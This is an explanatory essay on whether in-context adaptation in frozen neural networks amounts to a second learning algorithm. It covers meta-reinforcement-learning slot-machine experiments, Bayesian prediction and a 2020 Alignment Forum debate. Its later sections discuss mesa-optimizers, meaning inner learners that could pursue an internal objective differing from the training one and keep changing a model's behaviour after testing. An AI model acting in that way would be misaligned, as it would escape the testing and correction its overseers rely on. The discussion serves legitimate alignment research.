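# When adaptation inside a trained network counts as a second learning algorithm

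## Weights, activations and the question of a second learner

In-context learning occurs when a trained neural network improves at a task as it sees more of that task, while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. For example, a language model that reads a few English words with their French translations will often translate the next word correctly. Some researchers hold that training has produced a second learning algorithm that runs inside the network, while others hold that the network is a fixed function that has received a longer input.

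*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) recounts that Cotter, Conwell and Younger advocated "fixed-weight learning" in the 1990s, and in 2001 Hochreiter and colleagues trained a network to do regression in this way. The phrase "in-context learning" came later, from a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues on the language model GPT-3. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), their definition was broad enough to cover any language model, and later work narrowed it to transformers. A more neutral word is adaptation, which here means any change in a frozen network's behaviour caused by what it has seen so far, whether or not the change counts as learning.

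### Where a network keeps information

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The weights are the numbers that govern those steps. They start out more or less random, and outer training adjusts them, usually by gradient descent. This method measures the network's error on some data, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced it, makes those changes and repeats. The activations are the temporary values that the network computes while processing a particular input. Once outer training ends, developers normally freeze the weights, so any information the network then gains about its current situation must be held in its activations.

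Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, call the two routes in-weight learning and in-context learning. They liken weight changes to synaptic changes in the brain, and activations to working memory. They add that in-context learning can be understood as a form of inference. The dispute is over whether such inference also counts as a second learning algorithm.

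Networks differ in how they carry activations forward. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers of fixed length, its hidden state, and overwrites it at every step. *Differentiable Bandit Exploration* (2020) sets this out for an agent that chooses among gambling machines. If aₜ is the machine it chose at step t and rₜ is the reward that followed, the new state is

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, aₜ, rₜ; Φ)

and the agent picks machine i next with a probability proportional to exp(wᵢ · sₜ). Here Φ and the wᵢ are weights, the same at every step, and only the state s changes. It starts at zero. The aim is for outer training to make it track a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to prediction. For gambling machines with fixed odds, the counts of wins and losses on each machine are enough.

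A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has no hidden state of this sort. For each item of its input, it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. At each new step, it compares the current item with all the earlier keys and combines the values whose keys match. Software usually stores the keys and values to save work, but the result is the same as if the network reprocessed its whole history each time. The lack of a hidden state matters less to the dispute than it may seem, because a hidden state is computed from the history, and a large enough transformer with access to that history can compute the same summary. The size of the network's working memory does matter. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found that it limited how well their networks could adapt, whereas researchers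 usually expect the number of weights to be the limit.

The line between weights and activations is also partly a matter of bookkeeping. Suppose that a layer with weights W receives the vector x when there is no context, and x + d when there is. Then

W(x + d) = (W + W d xᵀ/|x|²) x

so the output is the same as if the context had been absent and the weights slightly different. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a result of this kind for a transformer block, and *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) likewise rewrites a transformer's stored keys and values as a change to the weights. Nothing has altered the stored weights, though. The correction in the equation depends on x, so it differs from one query to the next, and it vanishes when the context does.

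A network's weights don't have to be frozen after deployment. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) studies agents that can keep adapting through their context, through updates to their weights, or through both. A network with frozen weights is still the clearest case, because ongoing outer training cannot be the source of any adaptation it shows.

### One agent under two descriptions

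Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a small recurrent network to choose between two slot machines, each with a fixed payout rate unknown to the network. Trying the worse machine gives information about it but uses up a pull that could have gone to the better one. For each episode, they drew a new pair of machines, with both payout rates chosen at random between 0 and 1, and let the network make 100 pulls. At each pull, the network received its last choice, the last reward and the trial number. Outer training adjusted the weights over 20,000 such episodes to raise the total reward. Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and gave the network 300 new episodes, resetting the hidden state at the start of each.

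The frozen agent still plays each new pair well. This was an early success of meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward on many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to each new one. The adaptation depends on the outcomes of the pulls, since performance fell to chance when Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs.

Suppose one machine in a new pair pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. It is natural to say that the agent learns which machine is better over the next hundred pulls. Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the network's dynamics "implement a second, quite separate RL [reinforcement learning] procedure". In *RL²*, a paper from the same month, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) say that the weights of such an agent encode a fast learning algorithm, which outer training has found slowly, and that the activations hold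 the algorithm's state on the current problem.

But we can also describe the agent as computing a fixed function of its history. It will return the same probabilities whenever it sees the same sequence of pulls and payouts, because F and Φ don't change. On this description, all the learning took place during the 20,000 training episodes, and the agent is now applying the result.

These descriptions are compatible. Wang and colleagues use both, since their formal set-up defines each action as a function of the whole history of the episode. A simple handwritten rule for choosing between two slot machines shows the same thing without a network. The rule scores each machine by dividing its number of wins plus one by its number of pulls plus two. It then plays the machine with the higher score, or stays with the current one if the scores are tied. With 3 wins in 4 pulls on machine A and 1 win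 in 3 on machine B, the scores are 4/6 and 2/5, so the rule plays A. If A then loses five times in a row, its score drops to 4/11 and the rule switches to B. The rule is a learning algorithm, though a crude one, even though the rule itself never changes.

Kirsch and colleagues define a supervised learning algorithm as a mapping that takes a set of examples and a new query and returns a prediction, with predictions that improve as the set of examples grows. Outer training also meets this definition. Gradient descent is a fixed function that takes the data, the starting weights and the random seed and returns the final weights. So being a fixed function doesn't rule out learning, since every learning program is a fixed function at some level.

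Researchers still disagree about which further facts about the network would justify saying it contains a second learner. A giant table with one entry for each possible history would be a poor candidate for a learner, but the network cannot be such a table in practice. Each pull has four possible outcomes (two machines, win or loss), so there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible histories of 100 pulls, and outer training covered only two million pulls. The network must therefore treat many histories alike. If it kept only the counts of wins and losses for each machine, the 10⁶⁰ histories would shrink to 176,851 cases. This method would work well for pairs of machines with fixed odds but badly for machines whose odds drift. The agent's success on the pairs it was built for doesn't show whether it could cope with drifting odds.

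### Why history matters when something is hidden

Outer training predictably produces an agent that uses its history here, because the payout rates are part of the situation and the agent cannot see them. This makes the problem partially observable. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard account: one observation does not identify the underlying state, so the best action depends on the whole history, or equivalently on the belief, which is the probability of each possible state given that history. Forty wins in fifty pulls of machine A are much stronger evidence about its payout rate than a single win, and a policy (the rule that turns what an agent has seen into an action) that used only the latest pull would ignore that evidence.

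Calculating the belief exactly usually takes too much compute, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Designers therefore often let a recurrent network compress the history into its hidden state, as *Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control* (2021) explains.

The same reasoning applies whenever an agent does not know which of several tasks it is facing. Memory is then useful because experience so far in the episode carries information about which task it is, as *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) explains. One exception is when machine A is the better one in every pair, since the agent can then always play A and forget everything. In other cases uncertainty changes the best behaviour considerably, and *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) proves that the best policy under uncertainty may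 take actions that are wrong in every environment the agent might be in. For example, suppose one machine pays 60% of the time and another pays 40%, in unknown order, and a third lever never pays but lights a lamp over the better machine. An agent with a hundred pulls that does not know the order should start with the third lever, even though an agent that knew the order would never pull it.

An agent that pulls the lamp lever and then heads for the lit machine looks very much as if it is trying to find something out. Reward maximisation also favours exactly this behaviour when the order is hidden, so a sceptic can accept every observation of it and deny that it is evidence of anything further.

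### From responding to learning

Conditioning means producing an output that depends on the history, as a conditional probability depends on what is given. Learning ought to involve more than that. Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning* reproduces the usual definition, by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell: a program learns from experience E, for a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance on T, as measured by P, improves with E.

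Mitchell's definition requires performance to improve with experience, and a thermostat shows why. Many thermostats condition on history as well as on the current temperature. If the heating comes on at 18 degrees and goes off at 20, whether it is on at 19 depends on which threshold the room crossed last. But the thermostat handles its thousandth cold evening the same way as its first. A device that timed how long the house took to warm up, and used the timings to start the boiler at a better time the next day, would meet the definition.

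The frozen agent also meets this definition if E and T are specified carefully. Its choices improve with more pulls within an episode, but it is no better at its 300th pair than at its first, because its hidden state returns to its starting value after each episode. Maclin, in *Machine Learning*, quotes an older definition from Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1983 that learning consists of adaptive changes that let a system do a task more effectively "the next time". Whether the slot-machine agent learns in Simon's sense depends on whether the next time is the next pull or the next pair.

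Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) set the bar lower still in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. They count any sequence task as eliciting some in-context learning if the best policy with access to earlier observations beats the best policy that sees only the current observation and the time step. This includes every task where memory helps, even repeating a list of numbers after a delay. They concede that so broad a definition may seem to make the term meaningless. But they argue that a model which reads a truly novel definition and then uses it to answer questions has surely learned something, and that it is a small step from there to a model which works out whom a pronoun refers to. However, a series of small steps can lead to cases very different from the first, and Lampinen and colleagues themselves point out that very simple word-counting models adapt to context without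 generalising in any interesting way.

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) argues that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning, but reports from a large set of experiments that language models have only a limited ability to learn unseen tasks this way.

Alignment researchers care about a second learner because they test and correct a model before its release, while a learner running inside it could keep changing the model's behaviour afterwards in response to new inputs. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that searches for options scoring high on an objective represented inside it. Researchers care most about whether the second learner could be one, because inner alignment is the problem of making that objective match the training objective.

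Six criteria have come up in the argument over when adaptation deserves to be called a second learning algorithm:

- **Improvement with frozen weights.** The network does better on a new task as it sees more of it.
- **Agreement with Bayesian prediction.** Its outputs match the forecast made by averaging over all hypotheses, each weighted by its probability given the data.
- **An identifiable update rule.** Researchers can find a procedure inside the network, such as gradient descent, that turns data into better predictions.
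- **Success on unfamiliar tasks.** The improvement also appears on tasks unlike those in training.
- **New knowledge.** The network builds up understanding that outer training never stored, which *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues fixed weights cannot sustain over millions of steps.
- **An objective of its own.** The network represents a goal and selects its outputs by how well they serve it.

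## Recurrent agents that improve after training stops

Improvement with frozen weights is the easiest of the six criteria to test, and researchers had networks that met it decades before large language models existed.

### Learning with fixed weights

In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that a recurrent network whose weights never change can approximate a learning algorithm that works by changing weights. The theorem covers most of the networks and learning algorithms then in use.

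Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, explain the idea for a single connection. An ordinary learning rule computes the connection's new weight from its input, its output, the error and its old weight. A small recurrent network can compute the same function and feed its output back into its input, so the "weight" becomes a signal going round the loop. A unit that multiplies two signals replaces the connection, and multiplies the input by the looping signal as the connection did by the weight. The learning rule runs as before, but it changes only activations.

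An engineer who builds such a network by hand must already know the learning rule. Younger and colleagues instead use gradient descent to find one. They regard any recurrent network with random weights as a very inefficient learning machine, which ordinary training can improve if the data come from many different tasks.

One of their tests used the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs, such as AND and OR. The network was given 256 random examples of each of 100 randomly chosen functions, one function after another. At every step it received two inputs and the correct answer to the previous example, so it could identify the current function only by relating past inputs to past answers. After training, an LSTM (long short-term memory, a recurrent network with gates that control what enters and leaves its memory) learned a new function in about ten steps. This is close to the fastest possible,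 because a Boolean function of two inputs has four rows in its truth table, and random examples take a little over eight steps on average to cover all four.

Younger and colleagues then looked at the memory cells and found that the network stored the current function as a binary code on four neurons. This could be learning or lookup, since four bits are just enough to write out a truth table and also just enough to number sixteen known functions. A test with quadratic functions is less ambiguous. Each function had six coefficients that could take any value between −1 and 1, so no list could have contained them all, yet the network needed only about 35 examples to settle on a new one.

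### From correct answers to rewards

Meta-RL uses the same arrangement, except that the network receives a reward instead of the correct answer. This makes the problem harder because a reward only reflects how well the chosen action turned out, so the agent has to try other actions to learn about them.

Training goes through these steps:

1. Draw a task at random from a family of related tasks, such as a pair of slot machines with new payout rates, and set the hidden state to its starting value.
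2. Give the network its current observation, its last action and its last reward. The network updates its hidden state and returns a probability for each action.
3. Draw an action from these probabilities, pass it to the environment, and collect the reward and the next observation.
4. After a block of such steps, use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the weights, so that the network collects more total reward in future.
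5. Go back to the first step and draw a new task.

The test is the same as training, except that the weights stay fixed. During training, the outer algorithm uses the reward to change the weights, and the network also receives the reward as an input that changes its hidden state. In the test, the reward affects the agent only as an input, which is why performance fell to chance when Wang and colleagues removed that input.

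Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, also altered this input. Their agent chose between a lever that always gave a reward of 1 and a risky lever that sometimes gave 4. The part of the network that chose the actions received the reward prediction error (the reward obtained minus the reward expected) instead of the reward itself. When the experimenters subtracted 4 from this signal each time the risky lever gave a reward, the frozen agent chose that lever less often.

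The two research groups that introduced this method in 2016 reset the agent's memory at different points. Wang and colleagues gave each task a single episode and reset the hidden state at its start. Duan and colleagues let the agent play several episodes of the same task and reset the hidden state only when the task changed. Their network also received a flag marking the end of each episode, and outer training maximised the total reward over all the episodes on a task. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this objective implicitly requires the agent to explore quickly, because what it finds out early raises its reward in later episodes.

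Duan and colleagues tested this in small mazes, where the agent had two episodes to reach a target that stayed in the same place. Successful routes took 52 steps on average in the first episode and 39 in the second. The agent's memory was imperfect, and it sometimes searched the maze again as if it had never found the target.

### How well the frozen agents play

Slot machines make a good test because mathematicians have worked out strong strategies for them. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate for each machine from its current beliefs and plays the machine with the highest draw. UCB (upper confidence bound) plays the machine whose payout rate could plausibly be highest, which favours machines it has rarely tried. The Gittins index gives each machine a score that includes the value of learning more about it. Playing the machine with the highest score is optimal when play is endless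 and later rewards count for less.

Researchers compare strategies by their regret, the expected reward lost by not always playing the best machine. With payout rates of 70% and 30%, each pull of the worse machine adds 0.4 to the regret. On pairs of machines with independent payout rates, Wang and colleagues' frozen network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher regret than the Gittins index. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training runs with different settings, so a typical run may have done worse.

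Duan and colleagues varied the number of machines and pulls. This table gives the average total reward over 1,000 new problems for three of their nine settings:

| Machines | Pulls | Random play | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

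The network can slightly beat the Gittins index because outer training fitted it to a fixed number of pulls, and because Duan and colleagues had to approximate the index. But with 50 machines and 500 pulls, it did much worse than the index. To find out why, they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy, and it then did as well as that strategy. So the network could represent a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning had found.

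Outer training can also fail more completely. In another experiment, the 2018 team showed their agent two unfamiliar images, one of which always earned a reward, and shuffled their left and right positions on every trial. A successful agent guessed on the first trial and chose correctly from then on, even with images it had never seen in training. Only 14 of the 50 networks they trained reached this level.

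When training succeeds, the strategy a network learns depends on its training tasks. In 2016 Wang and colleagues also used pairs of machines whose payout rates add up to 100%, so that every win on one machine is evidence against the other. Networks trained on these pairs played them about as well as the Gittins index, and better than a network trained on independent machines. They did worse than that network when the machines were independent.

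Wang and colleagues also built a real version of the lever that lights a lamp. Of eleven machines, one paid 5, nine paid 1, and the last paid between 0.1 and 1, an amount that indicated which machine paid 5. The agent had five pulls. Trying the ten ordinary machines until one pays 5, then staying with it, earns 11 on average. Pulling the informative machine first earns an average of 0.55 on that pull and 5 on each of the other four, for an average total of 20.55. The trained agent pulled the informative machine once and then pulled the machine that paid 5 every time.

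### Repeating a win or keeping count

These scores don't show what the network is computing. One participant in the later debate about the 2018 paper suggested that such an agent might be following a very simple rule, such as picking whichever machine had recently given the most reward. In the simplest version, the agent plays the same machine again after a win and switches after a loss, so it only needs to remember the last pull.

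Suppose machine A pays 70% of the time and machine B pays 30%. On the first pull, the rule has to guess, so it earns 0.50 on average. After that, it stays on A with probability 0.7 when it is there, and leaves B with probability 0.7 when it is there. It is therefore on A 70% of the time from the second pull onwards, and earns

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

per pull. It never does any better. An agent that counts wins and losses, and explores enough, gets closer and closer to 0.70.

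The simple rule has no weights to change, yet it plays better on its second pull than on its first. It would also fail without the reward input. Improvement with frozen weights and failure without rewards therefore don't distinguish the two agents. The simple rule stops improving after a single pull while the other agent continues, so they can be distinguished by the shape of their learning curves.

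Some histories also distinguish the simple rule from an agent that keeps counts. Suppose A has won 8 times in 10 pulls, B has won once in 4, and the latest pull was a loss on A. The simple rule switches to B. The counting agent scores each machine by (wins + 1)/(pulls + 2), which gives 9/12 for A and 2/6 for B, so it stays with A. If we reorder the same fourteen pulls so that the last one is a win on A, the simple rule chooses A instead of B, and the counting agent still chooses A.

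The 2018 paper shows the trained network trying both machines at first and gradually settling on one, which the simple rule of repeating the last win never does. The network settles more slowly when the payout rates are 60% and 40% than when they are 75% and 25%.

Between the two extremes lies a family of rules that psychologists know as Rescorla–Wagner learning. The agent keeps a value V for each machine and updates it after each pull:

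V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and α is the learning rate. If V is 0.5 and the machine wins, V rises to 0.55 with α = 0.1 and to 0.75 with α = 0.5. With α = 1, V is just the machine's latest result. If α is 1/n on a machine's nth pull, V is the fraction of its pulls that won. A low rate suits machines with stable odds, but if the odds change often, a high rate is better because old results soon become useless.

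In 2016, Wang and colleagues tested whether a network could adjust its own learning rate. The odds changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and the network could infer which kind it was in only from its wins and losses. With its weights frozen, the network had lower regret than a Rescorla–Wagner learner with the best fixed rate. The learning rate α that best explained the network's choices was higher in the episodes where the odds changed quickly.

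The 2018 paper repeated the test with a design other researchers had used on people. The odds held steady for 100 trials and flipped every 25 trials for another 100, with either block first. After 40,000 training episodes, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and ran 400 more episodes. The fitted learning rate rose when the odds were volatile and fell when they were stable, as it had in people. About 37% of the network's units tracked the volatility.

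Wang and colleagues stress that these learning rates are orders of magnitude larger than the outer algorithm's rate of 0.00005. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the fitted rate is the fraction by which an estimate moves towards the latest result, while the outer rate scales small changes to thousands of weights. Better evidence of a second algorithm is that the fitted rate follows the volatility within an episode while the weights stay fixed. But a fitted rate only describes behaviour. An agent that calculated the probability that the odds had just flipped would also appear to change its α, even if it didn't store one.

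### The two-step task

Another experiment tests whether the learned procedure differs in kind from the algorithm that produced it. A model-free learner strengthens whatever action came before a reward, while a model-based learner also uses knowledge of where each action leads.

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish model-free from model-based learning. In the 2018 version, the agent first chooses left or right. Left leads to a red state 80% of the time and a blue state 20% of the time, while right does the reverse. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities occasionally swap. Suppose the agent goes left, lands in the less likely blue state, and gets a reward. A model-free learner will tend to go left again, whereas a model-based learner will go right, because the reward is evidence that blue is now the better state.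 If it is, the probability of reward is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for going right and 0.26 for going left.

The outer algorithm was model-free, but after 10,000 training episodes, the frozen network behaved like a model-based learner in 300 test episodes. Wang and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2016 with slightly different odds. A model-free system can produce this pattern if it represents the situation in the right way, and they suspected that their network did so. For instance, it could remember which state was last rewarded and follow a fixed rule of taking the action that usually leads there. The weights can encode this rule because left leads mostly to red in every episode.

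The 2018 paper also examines how rewards from several trials back affect the current choice, and argues that the pattern rules out a model-free alternative. The network's reward prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89), but that algorithm only had to infer the probability that red was currently the better state. The match is good evidence that the network tracks this probability. It is much weaker evidence that the network looks ahead and compares the consequences of its actions, because a fixed habit that used the same probability could make the same choices.

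### The case for a second algorithm

Wang and colleagues call the network's procedure a second reinforcement learning algorithm for two main reasons. It runs while the weights are frozen, so the outer algorithm cannot be doing the learning. It also works differently from the outer algorithm, as the volatile machines and the two-step task show.

But a fixed function of the history would also run with frozen weights, so we can't use this to choose between the two descriptions. The differences show that the network isn't running a copy of the outer algorithm, but that is true of nearly every trained network. A network that plays Pong doesn't perform gradient descent when it moves its paddle, and nobody concludes from this that it contains a second learning algorithm. The differences are interesting only if we already have another reason to call the procedure learning.

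The best reason to call the procedure a learning algorithm is that it tries out options, keeps a running estimate of how good they are, and changes its choices accordingly, as researchers expect a hand-written reinforcement learning algorithm to do. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes the trained network both as a "free-standing" reinforcement learning algorithm and as learning by conditioning on one more data point.

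Evidence also comes from the brain, the main subject of the 2018 paper. Wang and colleagues proposed that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex by changing its synapses, and that the prefrontal cortex then learns quickly through its own activity. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a later experiment by Hattori and colleagues on a task in which the rewarded choice kept reversing. Improvement between sessions depended on changes to synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, while improvement within a session depended on recurrent activity in the same region. This supports the idea of two separate processes in the brain, but it doesn't show what the fast one computes.

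### The 2020 dispute

The 2018 paper caused an argument in 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI alignment. Adam Scholl had summarised the paper and an interview with Matthew Botvinick, one of its authors. Scholl thought the result was a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization, and tentative evidence that training tends strongly to produce mesa-optimizers. Scholl was alarmed that the researchers had apparently not been trying to build an inner learner. In Botvinick's account, it emerged when they used reinforcement learning to train a network with memory on a series of related tasks.

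The 2016 papers make this effect sound less spontaneous. Wang and colleagues wrote that their key concept was to train a recurrent network to implement its own reinforcement learning procedure. Duan and colleagues treated the agent's learning process as what to optimise. The published experiments were designed to produce the effect, though it may well have surprised Botvinick's group when they first noticed it.

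Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that the result followed from very basic theory. The payout rates are hidden, so of course the trained agent explores first and then plays the better machine. Shah saw no difference in principle between this and a Pong-playing network looking at the ball before moving the paddle. Shah thought people were talking about learning algorithms because researchers had already studied slot-machine problems and called the solutions learning algorithms. Shah considered the paper almost no evidence that neural networks contain search algorithms.

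Shah thought it reasonable to say both that the agent conditions on its observations and that training has produced a separate learning algorithm. Any intelligent system trained by deep reinforcement learning would presumably have to learn while running. Shah and Scholl therefore disagreed mainly about how surprising the result was and what it implied.

I think Shah's argument is right about the implications but slightly overstates how much theory can predict.

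Theory describes the best possible policy, but training doesn't always find it, as the shortfall with 50 machines shows. The experiments were needed to establish that ordinary training gets close on small problems. But they measured choices and rewards, and a network that searches through its options can make the same choices as one that doesn't. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the term mesa-optimizer, agreed with Shah on this point and said that the result was neither new nor evidence about the internal structure of models.

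A follow-up essay on the forum used weather forecasting to show that conditioning turns into learning gradually. Suppose rain always lasts exactly two days. A forecaster that has seen one rainy day will predict another, which is just conditioning. Next, suppose rain becomes more likely the longer it has been raining. The forecaster now gets better at predicting rain as it sees more rain. Finally, suppose the patterns themselves drift, so that rain sometimes comes in long streaks and sometimes alternates with sun. A good forecaster must now work out from recent days which pattern holds, and this begins to look like a general learning algorithm. The essay still drew a meaningful distinction between such an algorithm and a very good conditional model. One reply compared this distinction to the one between warm and hot water, rather than the one between water and ice.

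### The timing argument

Hubinger also offered an explanation of why training produces inner learning. The outer algorithm can update the weights only after the agent has acted and received a reward. If choosing a good action requires the agent to work something out from what it has just observed, the update comes too late to help, so the network has to work it out itself. More generally, Hubinger argued that if every efficient policy that performs well has to carry out some operation, the network must carry it out, because the only alternative is gradient descent, which acts after the network has chosen.

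Another participant objected that an outer algorithm can update the weights after every step, so a win on machine A could change them before the next pull. The objector still expected a recurrent network trained this way to learn in its activations, so the timing of the updates could not be the basic reason it does so. Anything the network passes from one step to the next could also, in principle, be written into the weights between those steps. The timing argument would then apply only to what happens within a single step, and the objector was reluctant to call anything so short-lived learning.

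Hubinger answered with the example of language models. To predict what a person will write next, a model must infer from the prompt what the person is trying to do, before any update to its weights. The objector accepted that this is learning in the everyday sense, but pointed out that it needn't involve an inner reinforcement learning algorithm.

The objector's explanation was that gradient updates are a poor way to keep track of an episode. They change the weights in small steps, and the weights may not be arranged so that small steps lead from one set of counts to the next. Activations aren't limited to small steps, so a network can learn to move its estimate from 0.5 to 0.75 after a single win.

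Both explanations fit the experiments. When Wang and colleagues trained their network on pairs of slot machines, they processed the 100 pulls of each episode as one block, so a weight update came too late to help in the episode that produced it. Hubinger's argument applies fully to that case. The objection shows that his explanation isn't general, since inner learning would probably still be useful if the updates came sooner. Neither argument applies to the tests with frozen weights, where there are no updates.

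### Memory and rereading

The 2018 paper describes recurrence as necessary for the effect. GPT-3 improves with examples in its prompt, but it is a transformer and has no recurrent hidden state. Some participants wondered whether its adaptation should therefore count for less.

One reply was that recurrence makes no real difference, because a large enough transformer can recompute the hidden state from the history. With the slot machines, for example, a recurrent network can keep a running count of wins and pulls on machine A. A transformer might instead compare "machine A" with the keys of all the earlier pulls and average the results of those that match. If A has won 3 times in 4 pulls, both methods give 0.75.

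Another participant proposed a game in which rereading seems to fail. The player must first announce a number y and later reveal a number z such that f(z) = y, where f is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The player also wants z to be unpredictable. A recurrent network with a source of random bits can choose z at random, announce f(z), and keep z in its hidden state until the reveal. A transformer that has only the public history would have to recover z from f(z), which is not feasible.

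The same participant then noticed that including the random bits in the transformer's input fixes this, because it can reread them and compute z again. The exception therefore depends on the hidden state containing something that the history doesn't. The slot-machine agents' hidden state contains no such extra information. Only their choice of action is random, and the network receives each action as an input at the next step, so anyone with the weights and the history could reconstruct the hidden state exactly.

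A recurrent network can run faster than a language model because it doesn't have to go back over its history. It also has some control over what it stores, whereas much of a language model's history is text that other people wrote. These differences affect how much a network can adapt and how much computation that takes, but they aren't a reason to call the adaptation "learning" in one architecture and not the other.

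## Adaptation as Bayesian prediction

Rohin Shah argued in the 2020 dispute that basic theory already implies this kind of adaptation, and his point can be made exact for networks that make forecasts. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that if each training sequence comes from a hidden task, the forecasts with the lowest expected loss are the ones a Bayesian statistician would make.

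### What training on hidden tasks rewards

Suppose a network is trained to predict coin tosses, written as ones and zeros. For each training sequence, the experimenter takes a new coin, whose bias θ (its probability of giving a 1) is drawn from a fixed distribution called the prior. The network receives the tosses one by one but never receives θ. Before each toss, it outputs a probability q that the result will be a 1. Its log loss is −log q if the result is a 1 and −log(1 − q) if it is a 0, so a forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 if the result is a 1 and 2.30 if it is a 0.

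Take all the training sequences that begin with the same history h, and let f be the fraction in which a 1 comes next. The network can't tell these sequences apart, so it has to give the same q for all of them. Its average loss on the next toss is

−f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = f. The best forecast is therefore the frequency with which a 1 followed that history in training. With enough sequences, this frequency approaches the probability of a 1 given h. For any next observation x, the rules of probability give

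P(x | h) = Σ P(x | θ, h) P(θ | h)

where the sum runs over all values of θ (for a continuous bias, it becomes an integral). This is the posterior predictive. It averages the forecasts that the different biases would give, and weights each by the probability of that bias given the history. The weights follow Bayes' rule: P(θ | h) is proportional to P(θ) P(h | θ).

The network doesn't have to be given Bayes' rule, because the frequencies in the training data already reflect it. Most sequences that begin with five ones come from coins strongly biased toward ones, since other coins rarely produce such a start. Ortega and colleagues describe the data as "implicitly filtered" in this way.

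*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* gives a short proof that the result holds generally, not just for coins, and credits it to a 1975 paper by Aitchison. Any other forecaster's expected log loss is higher by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between its forecast and the Bayesian one, a measure of difference that is never negative. The article's example is a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 cm long. Average lengths vary across species around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The best forecast for the next insect is 13.8 cm, a little below the 14.3 cm average of the three, because most species are smaller.

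The posterior predictive also adapts quickly. Over a whole sequence, its log loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knew θ from the start by at most log(1/P(θ)). With sixteen equally likely hypotheses, like the sixteen Boolean functions in the 2001 experiment by Younger and colleagues, the excess loss is at most four bits, however long the sequence.

This result applies to an optimal network. Ortega and colleagues assume that the network can represent the posterior predictive, that its memory is large enough, and that outer training finds the minimum. The result does not cover how the network handles histories that training never produced, including sequences longer than those it trained on.

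Ortega and colleagues argue that a network could learn to adapt without anyone designing a family of tasks. If a network with finite memory trains on one endless stream of data, it must keep returning to some memory state. The stretches between returns then resemble separate training sequences, each with its own hidden starting conditions. The researchers warn that designers cannot easily control what such a network learns to adapt to. Their argument shows that a single stream can supply suitable data, but not how much adaptation ordinary training would produce.

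### Counting instead of calculating

Let the prior be uniform, so that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and suppose that 32 tosses have given 5 ones and 27 zeros. A coin with bias θ produces that exact sequence with probability θ⁵(1 − θ)²⁷. Because the prior is flat, the posterior density is proportional to the same expression, and statisticians call this distribution Beta(6, 28). The forecast for the next toss is its mean:

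∫ θ⁶(1 − θ)²⁷ dθ / ∫ θ⁵(1 − θ)²⁷ dθ = 6/34 ≈ 0.176

After k ones in n tosses, the forecast is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The handwritten slot-machine rule scored its machines with this formula, so its forecasts of the next payout were already ideal and only its exploration was crude.

The forecast takes the counts 5 and 27 from the context. The added 1 and 2 come from outer training, as does the fact that the order of the tosses doesn't matter. A network trained mostly on nearly fair coins, with a Beta(10, 10) prior, should instead use (k + 10)/(n + 20), which gives 15/52, or about 0.288, for the same tosses.

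A network can make these forecasts by keeping two counts in its activations. Each toss adds one to a count, and the output is a ratio computed from the counts. The network doesn't have to list the possible biases or multiply any probabilities, because outer training has already done the averaging. Researchers call this amortised inference.

Ortega and colleagues drew the ideal predictor as a grid with one state for each pair of head and tail counts, so heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same state. They trained a small LSTM on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a very similar grid.

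The plot shows something that good forecasts alone could not. Over ten tosses, a predictor can encounter only 1,023 different histories before making a forecast. If biases are drawn uniformly, even the rarest history would have appeared about 80 times in training, so a network could in principle have stored a separate answer for each one. A grid of counts, by contrast, needs only 55 states.

### Trained networks beside ideal ones

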